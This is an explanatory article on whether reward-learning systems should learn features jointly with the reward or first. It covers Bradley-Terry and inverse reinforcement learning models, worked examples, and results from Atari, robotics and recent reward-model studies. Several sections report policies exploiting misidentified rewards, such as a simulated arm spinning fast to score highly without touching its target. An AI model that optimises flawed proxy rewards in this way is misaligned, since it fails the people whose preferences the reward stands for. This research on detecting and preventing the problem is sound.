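# Learning features and rewards together, or securing the features first

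## What is the choice between joint and feature-first reward learning?

In reward learning, an AI system infers what a person wants from the person's behaviour or judgements, instead of being given an objective that a programmer wrote by hand. Writing the objective by hand is hard even for familiar tasks. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) used the example of highway driving, where a driver trades off following distance, speed, choice of lane and many other factors. Although both of them could drive, they did not believe they could write this trade-off down as a reward function.

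A system that learns the objective needs a set of features (the aspects of a situation that may matter) and a rule that turns those features into a score. Joint learning, or end-to-end learning, trains both at once from the same feedback. Feature-first learning obtains the features in one stage and infers the rule in a later one.

### Rewards, features and human input

In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) worked with a robot arm that carries a coffee mug past a laptop. The owner wants the mug kept away from the laptop because a spill would ruin the computer, and the robot has to learn this preference from what the owner does.

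A trajectory is the full course of one such movement. A reward function assigns each trajectory, or each single situation, a number that stands for how well it suits the owner. A feature is one measurable aspect on which that number may depend, such as the mug's distance from the laptop. The representation is the whole set of features, or the learned vector, through which the robot describes what it observes. In symbols,

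r(x) = g(f(x)),

where x is the raw observation, f computes the features and g, the reward head, turns them into a score. Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use nearly the same notation, and note that g is commonly just a weighted sum.

Suppose the owner's true reward is 0.05 times the mug's closest distance to the laptop in centimetres, minus the length of the path in metres. (The owner would like the robot to get on with it, too.) The mug's tilt does not matter to this owner, but it happens to differ between the paths:

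| Path | Closest distance | Length | Tilt | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight over the laptop | 0 cm | 1.0 m | 30° | −1.0 |
| Shallow curve | 20 cm | 1.2 m | 20° | −0.2 |
| Wide curve | 40 cm | 1.5 m | 0° | 0.5 |

The robot never sees the last column. It sees human input, and it needs a model of how that input depends on the reward.

One kind of input is the preference comparison, a judgement that one behaviour is better than another. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that the owner prefers trajectory a to trajectory b is

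P(a over b) = exp r(a) / (exp r(a) + exp r(b)).

The prediction depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding 10 to every reward in the table would change nothing. The wide curve's reward is 1.5 higher than the straight path's, which gives it an 82% chance of being chosen. The other 18% allows for mistakes by the person choosing. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in points predicts the chance of a win. They also assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, however obvious the choice, which would lower the 82% to 79%. The model dates from 1952 and is still used. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it as the source of the standard reward model, and *PrefMoE* (2026) builds on it to compare trajectory segments. Fitting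 it amounts to logistic regression on reward differences, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains.

The other kind of input is the demonstration, in which the owner performs the task, for instance by guiding the arm by hand. Inferring a reward from demonstrations goes by the name of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Here the usual model is the Boltzmann model:

P(a) = exp(β r(a)) / Σ exp(β r(b)), with the sum running over every trajectory b that the owner could have shown.

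The number β measures how reliably the owner acts on the reward. If the three paths in the table were the only ones possible and β were 1, the owner would demonstrate the wide curve 58% of the time, the shallow curve 29% and the straight path 13%. At β = 3 the wide curve's share rises to 88%, and at β = 0 the owner chooses uniformly at random. The case β = 1 is maximum-entropy IRL, whose name comes from a different derivation. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes that derivation, which considers all distributions over trajectories whose average feature values match the demonstrator's and picks the one with the highest entropy, because it assumes the least beyond that match. A real arm has a continuum of paths, so the sum over paths becomes an integral that the robot can only estimate.

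*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) unifies the two formulas by treating both inputs as a noisy choice from a set of options. In a comparison, the options are the two trajectories shown, while in a demonstration they are all the trajectories the person could have produced. The robot can only guess at the second set, and a wrong guess can lead it to infer the wrong reward.

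The robot learns by using the model to infer the reward from the owner's choices. Suppose it starts with two equally likely hypotheses, the true reward and a rival under which the owner cares only about short paths. The rival gives the wide curve a 38% chance of beating the straight path, so when the owner picks the wide curve, the probability of the true reward rises to 68%. Now suppose there is another rival, under which the owner cares only about keeping the mug upright, with a reward of −0.05 per degree of tilt. The difference between the wide and the straight path is again exactly 1.5, so this reward predicts the owner's answer just as well as the true one does. It predicts a demonstration of the wide curve slightly better (63% against 58%). Tilt is then a spurious feature, meaning that it goes along with the reward in the data but is not what the owner cares about. More answers about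 these two paths will never distinguish the tilt reward from the true one. The robot would need a case where keeping the mug upright doesn't go along with keeping it away from the laptop, such as an upright mug passing straight over the laptop.

The problem in the mug example is a general one. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls IRL inherently ill-posed because infinitely many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Much of the disagreement over joint versus feature-first learning is about what should supply the missing information.

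### From hand-written features to representation alignment

In early work, the designer chose the features by hand. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell posed the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour, and for large state spaces they approximated the reward by a linear function. Abbeel and Ng likewise assumed a true reward of the form w · φ(s), where φ(s) is a list of known features of the situation s (such as whether the car has just hit another or is in the middle lane) and w is the unknown list of weights. Under that assumption, they proved that the number of demonstrations sufficient to perform nearly as well as the expert grows in proportion to k log k, where k is the number of features. Their guarantee covers only performance, and the algorithm may never recover the expert's actual reward.

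Writing features by hand is laborious, though, and designers leave some out. Later methods built richer features from simple ones, for example by joining them into logical conjunctions. Wulfmeier and colleagues then replaced the weighted sum with a neural network, and showed that with wider convolutional layers it could also learn spatial features from raw input. In their framework, the older linear method is a network with a single linear output. In *Guided Cost Learning*, Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016) trained networks directly on a robot's state to learn a cost (a reward with the sign reversed) for real manipulation tasks such as placing a dish in a rack. Christiano and colleagues also learned rewards with neural networks, using comparisons of clips one to two seconds long, and used no hand-engineered features for Atari games.

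The proposal to secure the features first is partly a reaction to these methods. *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans* (Bobu and Peng, 2022) proposes keeping the expressive networks but using human input to shape the representation before anyone teaches the task. *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) reviews over 100 robotics papers and formalizes the idea mathematically.

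The setting is as follows. The owner and the robot observe the same events through different senses. The owner condenses the observations o_H into a representation φ_H(o_H) of what matters for the task, and the robot condenses its own observations o_R into φ_R(o_R), which is the f of the earlier formula. The alignment between the two is

ψ(φ_R, φ_H) = −min_F Σ ‖Fᵀφ_R(o_R) − φ_H(o_H)‖² − λ · dim(Φ_R),

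where the sum runs over all sequences of states, F is a matrix, dim(Φ_R) is the number of dimensions in the robot's representation and λ is a constant that the designer picks. The robot should have the φ_R that makes ψ as large as possible.

The formula is based on four requirements. The representation should capture everything relevant, so the formula includes a squared error, which is zero when F translates the robot's features perfectly into the owner's. It should capture nothing irrelevant, so the formula penalizes each dimension. Recovering the owner's features should take little human effort, so F has to be linear, since a complicated translation would take many human labels to fit. Finally, people should be able to interpret the representation. The formula has no separate term for this requirement; the paper argues that it follows almost automatically once recovery is easy.

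Suppose an owner's representation is a single number, the mug's distance from the laptop. A robot that stores the mug's position as centimetres east and north of the laptop has all the information it needs, but it still scores badly. The distance is 30 cm whether the mug is 30 cm east or 30 cm west, but a linear readout of the coordinates gives opposite signs for the two positions. Its best answer is zero for both, which gives a total squared error of 1,800. A robot that stores the distance itself has no error and a penalty of λ for its one dimension. If it also stores tilt, the penalty is 2λ.

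The last case shows a minor flaw in the penalty, which counts dimensions and does not distinguish a harmless spare feature from a spurious one. A larger difficulty is that φ_H is in the owner's head, and Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that they offer no practical way to solve the optimisation. The objective is therefore better read as a way to judge representations. A high score also may not lead to good behaviour. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) survey the same idea across cognitive science, neuroscience and machine learning in *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*, and report that closer agreement between two systems' representations does not always improve performance.

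### Three decisions inside one choice

The definition of ψ does not depend on when or how the robot acquired its representation, so a jointly trained network could in principle score well and a carefully taught feature set could score badly. The choice between joint and feature-first learning involves at least three decisions that a designer can make separately.

The timing decision is whether the features train before the reward or together with it. The data decision is what data the features are learned from. One option is reward feedback, meaning demonstrations or comparisons about the task itself. Another is human input about the features, such as feature traces (the owner moves the arm from where a feature is high to where it is low) or judgements of which behaviours are similar. A third is unlabelled data, with a proxy task such as reconstructing the robot's camera image. The freezing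 decision is whether the features stay fixed once reward learning begins or keep changing during it.

| Method | When features train | What teaches them | Frozen during reward learning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written features (Abbeel and Ng) | No training | The designer's knowledge | Yes |
| Deep networks on raw input (Finn and colleagues; Christiano and colleagues) | With the reward | Reward feedback | No |
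| Features taught one by one (Bobu and colleagues, 2022) | Before the reward | Feature-specific human input | Yes |
| Self-supervised pre-training | Before the reward | Unlabelled data | Either |
| Pre-training on many other tasks | Before the new task's reward | Reward feedback on those tasks | Either |

Pre-training on other tasks secures the features first, but uses the kind of data that people associate with joint learning. A single system can also return to learning features after it has started learning a reward. In an online version of the 2022 method by Bobu and colleagues, the robot already has some features and a provisional reward when the owner pushes its arm aside. If no reward built on the existing features explains the push well, the robot asks the owner to teach it a new feature and adds it to the set before updating the reward.

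If a robot with human-taught, frozen features beats a deep network that learned from demonstrations alone, that result by itself doesn't show which difference between them was responsible. They differ in when the features were learned, what data they were learned from, and whether they were then frozen.

### What each side claims

One argument for joint learning is that nobody can list in advance everything an owner might care about. If f discards the mug's distance from the laptop, no reward head can recover it, however powerful, as Bobu and colleagues (2022) themselves point out. A network that learns from raw input is not limited to features chosen in advance. Finn and colleagues argue that it also reduces engineering work and can learn cost functions for which experts' intuition is not good enough to design the features. Christiano and colleagues add that people can often recognise a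 behaviour they could neither demonstrate nor put into a formula, and their system learned a simulated backflip from about an hour of such judgements. As for the ambiguity, Finn and colleagues acknowledge that expressive networks lack the structure that hand-designed features impose. They address this with stronger regularisation and fresh samples of behaviour that the robot generates as it learns.

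Advocates of feature-first learning reply that the feedback was not meant to teach features. An owner who demonstrates the wide curve is showing the robot what to do, which gives only indirect evidence about which aspects of the scene matter. A network that learns the features and their combination together therefore needs a large and varied set of demonstrations to rule out rival rewards. Bobu argues in *Aligning Robot and Human Representations*, the abstract of a talk at MIT, that joint methods pick up spurious correlations and that the resulting behaviour does not generalise. On this view, if the robot first learns the concept of distance from a laptop, a single demonstration can be enough to show it what the owner wants. In the example, a robot whose representation includes distance and path length but not tilt cannot express the upright-mug reward, so that rival is ruled out before the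 owner answers any questions. Bobu and Peng also expect the learned features to help with later tasks, since a feature such as distance from the laptop is not specific to one task.

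## How does joint learning find features in feedback, and where has it worked?

A jointly trained reward network starts with random features, and each human judgement changes them slightly. The limits on what a single judgement can change explain much of how the method behaves.

### One training step

Suppose the owner prefers behaviour A to behaviour B. The network gives this choice the probability p = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). (Dividing the top and bottom of the Bradley-Terry fraction by exp r(A) gives the same expression.) The loss is −log p, which is near zero if the network was confident in the owner's actual choice and large if it was confident in the other one. The gradient, the direction of parameter change that raises the loss fastest, is

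∇loss = −(1 − p) · ∇(r(A) − r(B)).

Training takes a small step the opposite way, so r(A) rises relative to r(B).

Many reward networks end in a linear head, r(x) = w · f(x). For these, Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, split the gradient into two parts:

- for the head: −(1 − p) (f(A) − f(B))
- for the features: −(1 − p) (J(A) − J(B))ᵀ w

Here J(x) holds the derivatives of the features with respect to the parameters that compute them. The step on the head gives more weight to features that A has more of than B. The step on the features changes them so that A and B move apart in the direction the head already rewards. Joint learning takes both steps at once, while freezing the features leaves only the step on the head.

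The mug example can be worked through by hand with a network that has one feature, a weighted sum of four raw measurements: distance from the laptop (in units of 40 cm), uprightness (0 at a tilt of 30°, 1 at no tilt), path length in metres, and the colour of the mug. All four weights start at 0.1, the head's weight starts at 1, and the step size is 1. The owner prefers the wide curve to the straight path. The wide curve's measurements are higher by 1 for distance, 1 for uprightness and 0.5 for path length, and the mug's colour is the same on both paths.

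| Steps taken | Distance | Uprightness | Length | Colour | Head | p | 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 1.11 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 1.36 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.49 | 0.10 | 1.51 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The weights change only for measurements that differ between the two paths. Colour keeps its arbitrary starting weight, so the network hasn't learned that colour is irrelevant. Distance and uprightness get identical weights, because this comparison can't separate them. Length gets a positive weight even though the owner dislikes long paths, because the preferred path was longer.

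More varied feedback can correct this. Suppose the owner sees two upright paths that both stay 40 cm from the laptop, one 1.5 metres long and the other 2.0, and picks the shorter. The network gave that choice a probability of only 0.41, so the error is large, and only the length measurement differs between the paths. One step lowers the length weight from 0.49 to 0.04, and another such comparison would make it negative. If someone had frozen the feature after the third step, the head could only have rescaled it, and no positive scaling would have made the network score the shorter path higher. This small example illustrates the argument for letting reward feedback change the features.

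The last column of the table shows the learning pressure fading as the network fits the data. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) demonstrates a side effect of this in a two-layer network with 500 hidden units, trained to separate two classes of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network used both coordinates. When the points were shifted slightly, opening a narrow gap between the classes, the network learned to use only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different optimiser did not change this. Because the network already classified the points correctly, its errors had shrunk, and too little gradient remained for it to learn to use the vertical coordinate.

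The paper also proves, for very wide networks and two interacting features, that strengthening the dominant feature lowers the network's final response to the weaker one. Reward learning should be prone to the same effect, because the preference loss is the same cross-entropy loss applied to a difference of rewards. Ignoring the other features can prevent overfitting if the dominant feature is what the owner cares about, but if it is spurious, the result can be reward misidentification, where a reward predicts held-out feedback well but produces bad behaviour when a system optimises it.

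The network also learns less from some comparisons than from others. In the head's part of the gradient, the error 1 − p multiplies the difference between f(A) and f(B), so a pair that the network represents almost identically produces a small step, even if the network ranks it wrongly. Xie and colleagues measured whole gradients in language-model reward models and found that, among pairs with nearly equal errors, the gradient likewise grew with the distance between the representations. This is a drawback because a pair that differs in only one respect is often the best evidence about that respect. Their mathematical bound on the features' part of the gradient assumes that inputs with similar features also have similar derivatives, which can fail in the mug network. If the length weight were exactly zero, the feature would be identical for the 1.5-metre and 2.0-metre paths, but the owner's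 choice between them would still change the length weight.

Demonstrations can train features in a similar way. In the maximum-entropy method of Wulfmeier and colleagues, the training signal for each state is the number of times the demonstrator visits it minus the number of visits expected under the current reward. Backpropagation uses this difference to adjust the network, including its features. Rewards rise in states the demonstrator visits more often than expected, and the signal falls to zero once the visits match.

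### From toy grids to Atari

Wulfmeier and colleagues tested whether a network trained this way could work without ready-made features, using two benchmarks. Objectworld is a 32 × 32 grid scattered with coloured objects. A cell's reward is positive if the cell lies within three cells of the first colour and two of the second, negative if it is near the first only, and zero otherwise. In Binaryworld, every cell is red or blue, and the reward is positive where exactly four of the nine cells in a 3 × 3 neighbourhood are blue and negative where exactly five are. The demonstrations came from an optimal policy with 30% random actions mixed in.

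In the easier version of each task, the network received the measurements that define the reward, such as the distance to the nearest object of each colour. In the raw version it received only the contents of each cell, and convolutional layers, which scan small patches of the grid, had to learn the spatial relations. The raw version needed more demonstrations, but with enough of them it performed nearly as well as the easier version. The authors point out that it could not have done better, because the benchmarks calculate the true reward directly from the features given in the easier version.

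They expected features learned for the task to matter more with real images, because compressing an image into a few hand-made features loses information. They ran no experiments on images to test this. To reduce the number of demonstrations needed, they planned to combine the two approaches by pre-training the network as an autoencoder (a network that learns to compress its input and reconstruct it) on unlabelled data, then refining the features during reward learning.

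Two years later, Christiano and colleagues used human comparisons to learn rewards from images. In their system, a policy practised on the current reward while people compared pairs of clips of its behaviour and the reward network trained on their answers. They tried it on eight simulated robot tasks with 700 human comparisons each, and on seven Atari games with 5,500 each.

On the robot tasks, training on the learned rewards produced nearly the same performance as training on the true reward. But these tasks provide little evidence about feature learning, because the true rewards were at most quadratic functions of the network's inputs, and the paper acknowledges that a simpler method could have learned them.

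Atari is the better test. The reward network took four consecutive frames of 84 × 84 pixels as input, and the researchers blacked out the score so that the network could not infer the reward from it. They also ran versions with synthetic comparisons, in which a program always chose the clip with the higher game reward.

| Game | Outcome, compared with training on the true game reward |
|---|---|
| BeamRider, Pong | Equal or close with 3,300 synthetic comparisons |
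| Seaquest, Qbert | Nearly equal in the end with synthetic comparisons, but slower; with human comparisons the agent failed to beat Qbert's first level |
| SpaceInvaders, Breakout | Large improvement, but never equal with synthetic comparisons |
| Enduro | Better with human comparisons, because people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars |

On most games, human answers worked about as well as synthetic ones or slightly worse, although each human result comes from a single run. The system also learned behaviours for which no reward existed. After about 1,300 comparisons in the game Enduro, it learned to keep its car level with the other cars for much of the time, though changes in the background disrupted this.

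The timing of the comparisons mattered. When the researchers collected all of them at the start of training, some Pong agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless volleys. The early clips covered only part of what the agent would later do, so the reward network captured only part of the true reward. Comparisons collected later in training supply differences that the early ones lacked. The labour was also cheap. By the paper's estimate, 5,000 Atari labels took about five hours of work, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with roughly $25 for the computation.

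### Adversarial IRL and changed dynamics

A reward is most useful if it still works after the environment changes. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) showed that a jointly trained reward can fail after such a change for a reason unrelated to images or missing features.

Their method trains two components in turn. A policy acts in the environment, and a discriminator tries to distinguish its steps from the expert's. The discriminator estimates the probability that the expert took action a in state s as

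D = exp f / (exp f + π(a|s)),

where f is a learned function and π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes that action. The policy then trains on the reward log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π(a|s). As the policy improves, it also produces the samples needed to estimate the sum over possible behaviours in maximum-entropy IRL.

Many functions f explain the expert's behaviour equally well. For any function Φ of the state, we can add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount on future rewards. This doesn't change the optimal behaviour, because the added terms cancel along a path except at its ends. A learned reward may therefore include bonuses for actions that happened to lead towards the goal in the training environment. If somebody moves a wall, the same actions lead elsewhere, the bonuses no longer cancel, and the reward encourages the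 wrong route.

Fu and colleagues therefore gave f a fixed structure:

f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The function g depends only on the current state and is kept as the reward, while h accounts for the extra rewards. The ideal g provably equals the true reward up to a constant if the environment is deterministic, its states are sufficiently connected, and the true reward depends only on the state.

In their maze test, the agent learned its reward when the path to the goal passed to the left of a wall, then had to reach the same goal by passing to the right. Only the method with a state-only reward did so consistently. In a harder test, a simulated four-legged "ant" learned a reward for running forwards, and the researchers then shrank and disabled two of its legs. Under a new policy trained on the learned reward, the ant turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs. This policy scored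 130 on average, compared with 316 for a policy trained on the true reward. A policy transferred from imitation learning on the intact body scored −59.

This is good evidence that a learned reward can transfer to a new body where a learned behaviour can't. But the demonstrations came from a policy trained on the true reward, not from people. The tests also didn't change what counted as success, so they don't show what happens if a spurious feature stops correlating with the real one. The robustness came partly from the designers' decision to make the reward depend only on the state, which can lower performance. On the simulated half-cheetah, in a benchmark where nothing changed between training and testing, the state-only version scored 892 and the unrestricted one 1,840.

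### The case for joint learning, and where it stands in 2026

The Enduro car is perhaps the best illustration of why people find joint learning attractive. Nobody had to define a car for the network or specify how to measure "level with". Joint learning also uses the network's capacity for features relevant to the feedback, because the preference gradient builds features only where they help predict a judgement. An autoencoder, by contrast, has to store whatever helps reconstruct the image, including scenery. And because its features can still change, a jointly trained network can keep improving with more data and computation.

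Recent robotics work supports the claim about data, with a qualification about where the network starts. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model on video from over a million robot and human trajectories, using both comparisons and labels of how far a task has progressed. A program built most of these comparisons, for instance by pairing a successful attempt with a failed one, or a video with a copy that partly runs backwards.

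The researchers tested the model on scenes outside its training data and scored, from −1 to 1, how well it ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts. Training on progress labels alone gave a score of 0.31. Adding comparisons raised this to 0.54, and adding failed attempts to the data raised it to 0.64. The researchers also used the model's rewards to train a real robot arm, whose success rate on one task rose from 20% to 85% in up to 45 minutes of practice, compared with 55% under a rival reward model.

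But *Robometer* starts with features already learned from images and text, because it builds on a pre-trained vision-language model with four billion parameters. When Liang and colleagues replaced that model with a 500-million-parameter network from an earlier reward model and kept the same training objectives, the ranking score fell from 0.64 to 0.01. The two networks also differ in size and design, so the comparison overstates what pre-training alone contributes. Still, a million trajectories were not enough for the smaller network to learn a reward that ranked unfamiliar attempts properly.

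Other recent methods also use pre-trained features when human feedback is scarce. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) replaces raw pixels with pre-trained image embeddings in its visual control tests. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts with as few as ten labelled comparisons and uses a pre-trained video model's representation to label more pairs automatically before training the reward. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (2026) gets its first preference labels from embeddings that link images to text, and uses a more reliable judge to correct selected labels.

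Adversarial IRL is still used as a component. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) trains it on 100 demonstrations to get a prior reward for image-based tasks, and passes its image encoder to the policy. *OHP-RL* (2026) notes that some newer methods train the policy directly on comparisons, without a reward model.

Learning features and a reward together adds to what general visual pre-training provides. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned both the original vision-language model and *Robometer*, the same model after training on the million trajectories, on about 11,000 trajectories of robot failures and corrections. With all parameters trainable, the original model reached a ranking score of 0.10 and *Robometer* reached 0.80. *Robometer* had scored 0.44 before any fine-tuning on the new data, so most of its lead came from features and a reward that it had already learned together.

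## Why can a reward that predicts feedback accurately still rest on the wrong features?

*Robometer*'s ranking scores came from recorded attempts. A reward can rank recordings well and still produce bad behaviour when a system optimises it, because optimisation can lead to behaviour that no recording contains.

### Two features that always move together

Suppose the owner cares only about x₁, the mug's horizontal distance from the laptop, so the true reward is x₁. The robot also measures x₂, the mug's height above the table. In every training path, the arm happened to rise exactly as far as it moved sideways, so x₂ = x₁.

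The reward 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ equals x₁ on all of these paths, so it ranks every training pair correctly and predicts the same choice probabilities as the true reward. The same is true of any other pair of weights that add up to 1. Held-out comparisons from the same kind of path can't distinguish these rewards either.

Training is also likely to produce the equal split. If both weights start out equal, every comparison changes them by the same amount, as happened with distance and uprightness in the mug network. Weight decay, a common guard against overfitting, also favours the equal split because it penalises the sum of the squared weights, which is 0.5 for the equal split and 1 for the true reward.

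If the arm lifts the mug 4 units straight above the laptop, then x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 4, and the learned reward is 2. A path with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1 gets a reward of only 1, although the owner would much prefer it.

Such a path might seem too odd to matter, but a policy trained on the learned reward will look for it. The learned reward is the true reward plus an error of 0.5(x₂ − x₁), and a policy can raise the total by raising either part. Suppose the arm can spend 4 units of effort, and a unit of sideways movement costs 2 while a unit of lifting costs 1:

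| Plan | x₁ | x₂ | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move sideways only | 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Move both ways equally, as in training | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Lift only | 0 | 4 | 2.00 | 0.00 |

The learned reward ranks the three plans in the reverse of the correct order. With a smaller weight on height, the problem would still appear, but only at greater heights. For example, with weights of 0.95 and 0.05, the lift-only plan scores higher than the path at (1, 1) once the arm can lift the mug more than 20 units.

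### Three simulated robots

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) systematically studied this failure, called reward misidentification, in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They describe how the reward may use spurious features, or may combine the relevant variables in a way that only works on the training data.

Their main tests used three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to touch a target. In Feeding, a robot brings food to a person's mouth on a spoon, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm. The researchers took a policy trained on the true reward, replaced anywhere from none to all of its actions with random ones, and recorded 324 trajectories per task. They used the true reward to pick the better trajectory in every possible pair, which gave 52,326 comparisons. For testing they used 1,770 comparisons among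 60 other trajectories. They then trained a policy for a million steps on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

| Task | Test accuracy of learned reward | Success rate, policy trained on learned reward | Success rate, policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 0.966 | 0.100 | 0.827 |
| Feeding | 0.976 | 0.603 | 0.990 |
| Itch Scratching | 0.928 | 0.013 | 0.970 |

The policies failed because the learned rewards were wrong, not because the policies had trained badly. Tien and colleagues checked this by scoring the failing and successful policies with the learned reward. In Reacher, the failing policy scored 45.0 and the successful one 3.4. The failing policy also scored higher in the other two tasks, so the failing policies had optimised the learned rewards well enough.

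The Reacher arm folded up and spun very fast. In the training data, high angular velocity was weakly correlated with high reward, and the reward network had learned a small positive slope for it. Spinning took the velocity so far beyond its usual range that even a small slope produced a large reward, much like the weight of 0.05 on height. In Feeding, the robot moved the spoon towards and then past the person's head. In Itch Scratching, it kept the tool near the itch while turning the last part of its arm in a circle.

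More comparisons helped in only one of the three tasks. In Feeding, the success rate rose from 0.057 with 780 comparisons to 0.437 with 7,140 and 0.603 with 52,326, but it never exceeded 0.100 in Reacher or 0.013 in Itch Scratching. The evidence was also less varied than the number of comparisons suggests, since all 52,326 came from the same 324 trajectories.

Simple rewards seem less vulnerable. In HalfCheetah, a simulated runner, the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the reward network received as an input. The learned reward was clearly wrong only when it was trained on 780 comparisons. With 52,326 comparisons, the policy trained on the true reward scored 816 under the learned reward, while the policy trained on the learned reward scored 191. The remaining failure therefore came from training the policy.

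### What made the rewards worse

Tien and colleagues then varied the conditions to see which ones mattered. They first removed distractors, which are inputs that have no effect on the true reward. In Reacher these include the joint angles and angular velocities. The policy did much better without the distractors, and its performance fell almost linearly with the number left in.

In one set of runs, noisy answers also led to a far worse policy than perfect answers did, even though test accuracy was at least as high. The simulated user chose according to the Bradley-Terry probabilities, and fewer than 3% of its answers were wrong. Across the experiments, some rewards with an accuracy of 0.995 led to worse behaviour than rewards with an accuracy of 0.985 that were trained on less data.

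Larger reward networks improved the policy steadily only in Feeding, and only with the full set of comparisons. To see why a larger network could do harm, the researchers measured each learned reward's distance from the true one using EPIC, which ignores differences that don't affect the best behaviour. A large network was slightly closer to the true reward than a small one in the situations seen during reward learning (0.210 against 0.233), but further away in the situations that the policies reached during optimisation (0.707 against 0.598).

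When the reward network in the Feeding task received everything that the true reward depends on, the policy succeeded 97.3% of the time. (Matching figures elsewhere in the paper suggest that this run used a larger network than the main experiment, where the rate was 60.3%.) When the network received no information about the food, success fell to 4.0%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without information about the food, so the reward network needed this information even though the policy did not.

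In the Itch Scratching task, the robot has to touch the spot, move the point of contact by more than a minimum distance, and keep the force below a limit. The network received all the measurements needed to work out whether the robot had done this, but more data, larger networks, perfect answers and the removal of distractors all failed to produce a policy that could scratch. Performance rose sharply when the researchers added one ready-made input, "scratched", which indicates whether the robot has just made a successful scratching motion.

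The "scratched" result comes closest in the paper to supporting feature-first learning. It suggests that some features are hard to learn from comparisons even when the input includes every variable needed to compute them. Tien and colleagues suspect that the network learns simpler correlations that hold throughout a trajectory, whereas a scratch depends on several variables that matter only in combination. But "scratched" also nearly defines success. A programmer wrote it into the simulation, so the result is little evidence of whether a person could teach such a feature, for example through feature traces.

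### Correct features can leave the same ambiguity

A learned reward can go wrong by misusing a relevant input, as well as by relying on irrelevant ones. In the Feeding task, the main error involved the difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth, which the true reward depends on. The true reward uses the length of that difference, so being 10 cm behind the mouth is as bad as being 10 cm in front of it. The learned reward used the signed difference. Nearly all the training trajectories approached the mouth from the front, where the two versions agree. Removing distractors didn't help in this task because the error came from a relevant input.

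The network had received signed coordinates and would have had to compute the distance itself, like the robot that stored the mug's position as centimetres east and north of the laptop. Giving the network distance as a feature would have prevented this particular error. Feature-first learning would therefore have to supply relevant quantities in a usable form, not just choose the relevant inputs. The experiments don't show whether people can supply them, because Tien and colleagues tested no feature-first method and a program gave all the answers. The network's inputs were also short lists of measurements, so the results don't show how well comparisons teach features from camera images.

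Even features in a usable form can leave the reward ambiguous. In the mug example, horizontal distance and height were accurate, separate features, but they never varied independently. A robot could learn both first, freeze them, and still arrive at 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂.

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) tested a similar case in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*. In the picking task, a simulated robot had to handle the larger of two cubes. The larger cube was red in every training comparison, and the researchers swapped the colours for the test. A standard preference model was given each cube's size, colour and position, so it did not have to discover size as a feature. It predicted 98.0% of comparisons correctly with the original colours and 54.0% after the swap, little better than chance. When the model had to learn from images, its accuracy fell from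 83.3% to 16.7%, so it usually chose by colour.

The loss of accuracy varied widely between tasks. With the listed inputs, accuracy after the swap was still 83.0% for placing a cube and 98.7% for pushing one. So when features are perfectly correlated, other details of training determine which one the reward relies on.

Adding more of the same comparisons improved picking only a little. A model trained on picking and placing together scored 57.3% after the swap with 200 comparisons per task and 69.3% with 2,000. Hwang and colleagues improved accuracy more by adding a reason to each comparison, such as "the cube is larger". A language model turns the reason into a vector, and the method splits each trajectory's representation into a part that lies along this vector and a remainder. It trains the first part to explain the choice, and penalises any difference in reward between the two trajectories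 that comes from the remainder. With 1,000 comparisons per task, adding reasons raised the model's accuracy on picking from 60.0% to 82.0%. With 2,000, accuracy with reasons was 91.3%. When only a quarter of the comparisons came with reasons, it was 78.3%.

This method still learns its trajectory features and its reward at the same time, but its data now includes reasons, which are human input about the features. The result supports one part of the feature-first position, that people should say something about features as well as choose between behaviours. It does not show that the features must be learned first. However, a program supplied both the choices and the reasons, and every reason in this test was correct.

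### Feedback on the policy's own behaviour

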